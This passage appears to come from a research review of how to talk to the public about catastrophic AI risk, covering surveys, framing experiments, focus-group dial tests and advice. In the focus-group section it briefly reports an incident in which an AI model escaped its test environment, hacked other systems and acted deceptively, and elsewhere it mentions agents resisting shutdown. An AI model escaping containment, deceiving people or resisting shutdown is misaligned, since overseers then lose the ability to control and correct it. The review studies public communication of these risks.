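Leading with jobs could also give people the wrong idea of what alignment researchers fear. Job loss doesn't require misalignment, since an AI system that follows every instruction could still put millions of people out of work. A misaligned system could also escape human control without replacing any workers. People who hear only about jobs learn nothing about alignment, and they may feel misled if they discover that the campaign's organizers were mainly worried about extinction.

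Trippenbach and colleagues reply that public pressure over everyday harms can produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, outrage over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. They acknowledge that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots.

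This is a reasonable answer about policy only if the rules are broad enough, since a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't reveal whether an AI agent would resist shutdown. It also doesn't address the problem of honesty, which campaigners can largely avoid by discussing job losses as a serious harm in their own right and saying openly that loss of control is a separate concern.

### What changes people's estimates of the risk

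Some people change their estimates after hearing the case for extinction risk directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026, by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

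About 180 people attended the event, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys for 89 of them. Among those 89, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

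| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, estimates had no significant relation to how familiar people were with the arguments. Afterward, less familiar attendees tended to give higher estimates (the correlation between familiarity and estimated risk was −0.25). The average estimate rose, but the estimates of more and less familiar attendees diverged, though the experts' change came from only two people. The survey had no questions about party or worldview, so it can't show whether the event divided people politically.

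The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without attending. People who had just listened to an hour of discussion may have felt they were supposed to change their answers, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was self-selected, and Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, wrote the study. Attendees were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so 56.9% is an estimate for that situation rather than an overall forecast.

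*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, is a better-controlled test of how tone affects opinion. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers chose the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

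Readers found the fearful article less believable. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was slightly higher after the hopeful article, which made regulation seem more effective, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The fearful article did more to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development. A speaker who wants listeners to take the danger seriously may therefore need a different message from one who wants them to support a particular rule.

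These findings are tentative because only one article represented each tone, and the articles differed in content as well as emotion. Roniger also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. All three articles covered both misuse and loss of control, so the experiment can't show whether one worries people more than the other.

Vivid stories can raise concern too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others used statistics. Every story increased concern, and the paper recommends vivid stories with identifiable victims. That advice is harder to follow for a permanent loss of control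 over AI, which has no victims yet.

An explanation of the alignment problem may raise concern without describing a victim. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an article about superintelligence. It used an analogy in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from those who only seem honest. Afterward, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, so this pilot is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

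### Remedies from cultural cognition research

None of this research shows how to reach people whose group already distrusts the message. The two remedies Kahan describes are to recruit speakers with varied values and to present solutions that don't threaten listeners' identities. Both follow from the idea that people dismiss information when accepting it would set them against their own group.

The evidence for varied speakers comes from an experiment on attitudes toward the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. U.S. proposals to require the vaccine for schoolgirls had caused a bitter argument. Kahan and his collaborators divided 1,500 Americans into three groups. One received no information, another read arguments for and against the vaccine, and the third read the same arguments from fictional professors. Each professor had a photograph and a list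 of books, such as *The War on American Manhood*, that signaled certain values.

Given no information, hierarchical individualists already doubted the vaccine's safety more than egalitarian communitarians did. Reading the arguments without a named source widened the gap. It widened further when participants heard the side they were inclined to accept from a professor who shared their values, and the other side from one who didn't.

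The gap shrank when the professors switched sides. It also shrank when the two opposing professors' values were equally close to the participant's, so that neither side of the debate seemed to belong to the participant's group. Kahan considers this second arrangement a more realistic goal, since communicators can recruit varied speakers but can rarely find people who will argue against their own side.

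The published comparison is with the expected professors, the most divisive arrangement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that opposing teams of speakers can make a disagreement worse, but weaker evidence that a varied group of speakers is better than presenting the arguments without a speaker.

Impressive credentials may not solve the problem either. In another experiment, participants judged whether an author was a trustworthy expert on climate change, nuclear power or guns. The author always had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his position fitted their worldview.

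Kahan's evidence on solutions comes from 500 people who read newspaper articles. In two of the articles, a scientific panel found that the climate was warming, that people were causing it, and that the results could be catastrophic. The panel recommended stricter pollution rules in one article and more nuclear power in the other. A control group read about a proposed traffic signal.

Hierarchists and individualists were more likely to accept the findings when the panel recommended nuclear power, even though the remedy has no logical bearing on whether the climate is warming. The article about pollution rules backfired, leaving them more skeptical than the control group.

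Yet hierarchists and individualists were least skeptical in the control group. The nuclear article limited the backlash, but the experiment doesn't show that it persuaded them of anything they would otherwise have doubted. The result therefore doesn't fully support Kahan's advice to offer people a solution they like so that they will accept the problem.

Kahan's own research group ran all these experiments with American participants, and none of them were about AI. The theory behind them has also had mixed results in tests in South Korea and on AI, so a communicator can't assume that a remedy designed to reassure individualists about climate policy will also reassure them about AI.

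If a speaker believes that only an international limit on AI development would prevent a catastrophe, recommending something more popular instead would mislead the audience. But if several safeguards would help, it makes sense to mention ones that appeal to different groups.

### AI messages tested by ideology and messenger

Focus groups held in summer 2026 provide direct but limited evidence on who can deliver a warning about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they react to each part.

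In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. An endorsement by industry leaders could therefore widen the gap between the two groups, much as signals from party leaders can.

For the August groups, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a description of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the revised argument had a sizable persuasive effect and worked with both ideologies.

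This suggests that an actual event can be more convincing to conservatives than a warning from an AI executive. But the researchers also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanizes them, and added an acknowledgment to the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. These changes or different participants could explain some of the improvement. Focus groups are also too small and informal to measure how much each side changed.

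Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then moving to past incidents, and discussing catastrophe last. Trippenbach and colleagues propose a similar strategy but leave out the catastrophic risks. In July, participants supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which supports the argument that people can agree on rules without agreeing on the danger.

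Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring a way to turn off AI in a crisis, than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Conservatives were also more worried about China, and some conservative men feared that U.S. rules would do nothing to restrain it. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

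Roniger also found that Republicans saw more risk than Democrats but were less supportive of regulation. Frightening Republicans further might therefore do little to gain their support for a new agency. Democrats have since become the more concerned party, so this finding may no longer apply.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about statements on AI without revealing who had made them. 60% of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment, while 32% agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. This design measures how popular each idea is, but not whether people would react differently if they knew the speaker. A follow-up could test that by attributing the same statement to different people at random.

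In the same survey, almost equal shares of respondents said AI companies should face major fines or other penalties if their AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant (69%), instructs a terrorist (70%) or persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%). Loss of control can therefore draw as much support for penalties as harm to children when the question describes a specific event. The power plant scenario was far less extreme than extinction, though, and people may support a penalty without caring enough to campaign for it.

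Toscano and Stone also randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate. Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in several Republican-leaning states reacted against them. Respondents were predicting how they would vote, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, had already campaigned against limiting state laws. Still, the random assignment makes the survey stronger evidence than an ordinary poll would be that some AI rules can appeal to both parties.

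The rule a speaker proposes may matter as much as who the speaker is. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in three states to identify four things that could make AI policy partisan: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they prefer, who takes part in the debate and which part of government handles the issue. A speaker who presents alignment as a problem that only a large new federal agency can solve may therefore start an argument about the size of government.

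### Practical advice

The advice in the table draws on these results and on earlier findings about what experts and the public believe. Evidence is direct if it comes from tests of messages about AI, and indirect if it comes from opinion surveys or experiments on other subjects.

| Advice | Finding behind it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about catastrophic risk without dismissing present harms | Extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments | Strong and direct for readers' immediate reactions |
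| Explain the causal steps | Koçak and colleagues found that beliefs about causes were the most common root of disagreement over existential risk. About half of Wilson's readers reported more concern after an explanation | Moderate for what divides speakers, weak for what persuades listeners |
| Give conditional forecasts | The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave much higher estimates for rapid AI progress than for slow progress | Moderate but indirect |
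| State uncertainty | Expert estimates vary widely, and Roniger's readers found the most fearful article less credible | Strong that experts are uncertain, weak that saying so builds trust |
| Keep misuse and loss of control distinct | In Quinnipiac University's poll, misuse of AI concerned more people than autonomous AI did | Moderate but indirect |
| Avoid camp labels | Surveys that sort people by their answers find several groups, with many people between the most opposed ones | Moderate that the labels are inaccurate, weak that they polarize |
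| Seek messengers from several groups | Opposing teams of speakers widened the gap over the HPV vaccine, and conservatives were unmoved by AI executives | Moderate for vaccines, weak for AI |
| Describe specific safeguards | Engagious found conservatives more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation" | Weak but direct |

A speaker can explain the causal steps that could lead to a catastrophe as well as how bad it would be, such as how training can give an agent an unintended goal and why people might be unable to stop the agent. A skeptical listener can then say which step seems wrong. Someone who doubts that AI will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe needs a different answer from someone who thinks engineers will always be able to turn it off.

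The assumptions behind a conditional forecast are part of its claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's risk estimate is higher for rapid AI progress than for slow progress, so quoting only the higher figure would exaggerate the danger, while quoting only the lower one would hide how much the risk depends on the speed of progress. A speaker should also mention that individual experts give very different estimates.

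The Institute's estimates cover any catastrophe that AI causes, so it would be wrong to present them as the chance of losing control. A terrorist who uses AI to design a disease and an AI agent that resists shutdown are different problems, even if both could kill millions of people. Restricting access to a model might stop the terrorist but would do nothing about an agent that its own developer can't control. People who hear about both dangers together may support a safeguard against one and believe it also protects them from the other.

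Describing an argument is usually more accurate than labeling its supporters. Listeners can evaluate the statement "Some researchers expect developers to detect dangerous behavior in time," but they mainly learn which side to dislike from "accelerationists dismiss the risk." The label "accelerationists" would also be wrong for skeptics who want strict regulation.

A panel with a Republican who plays down the risk and a Democrat who warns about it has varied messengers, but it recreates the arrangement that widened the gap over the HPV vaccine. It would be better for people from both parties to explain why they are worried, and for people from both parties to raise doubts. Before a large campaign, organizers could survey Democrats and Republicans, show the message to a random half of each group, and check whether it changed the two groups' opinions by similar amounts.
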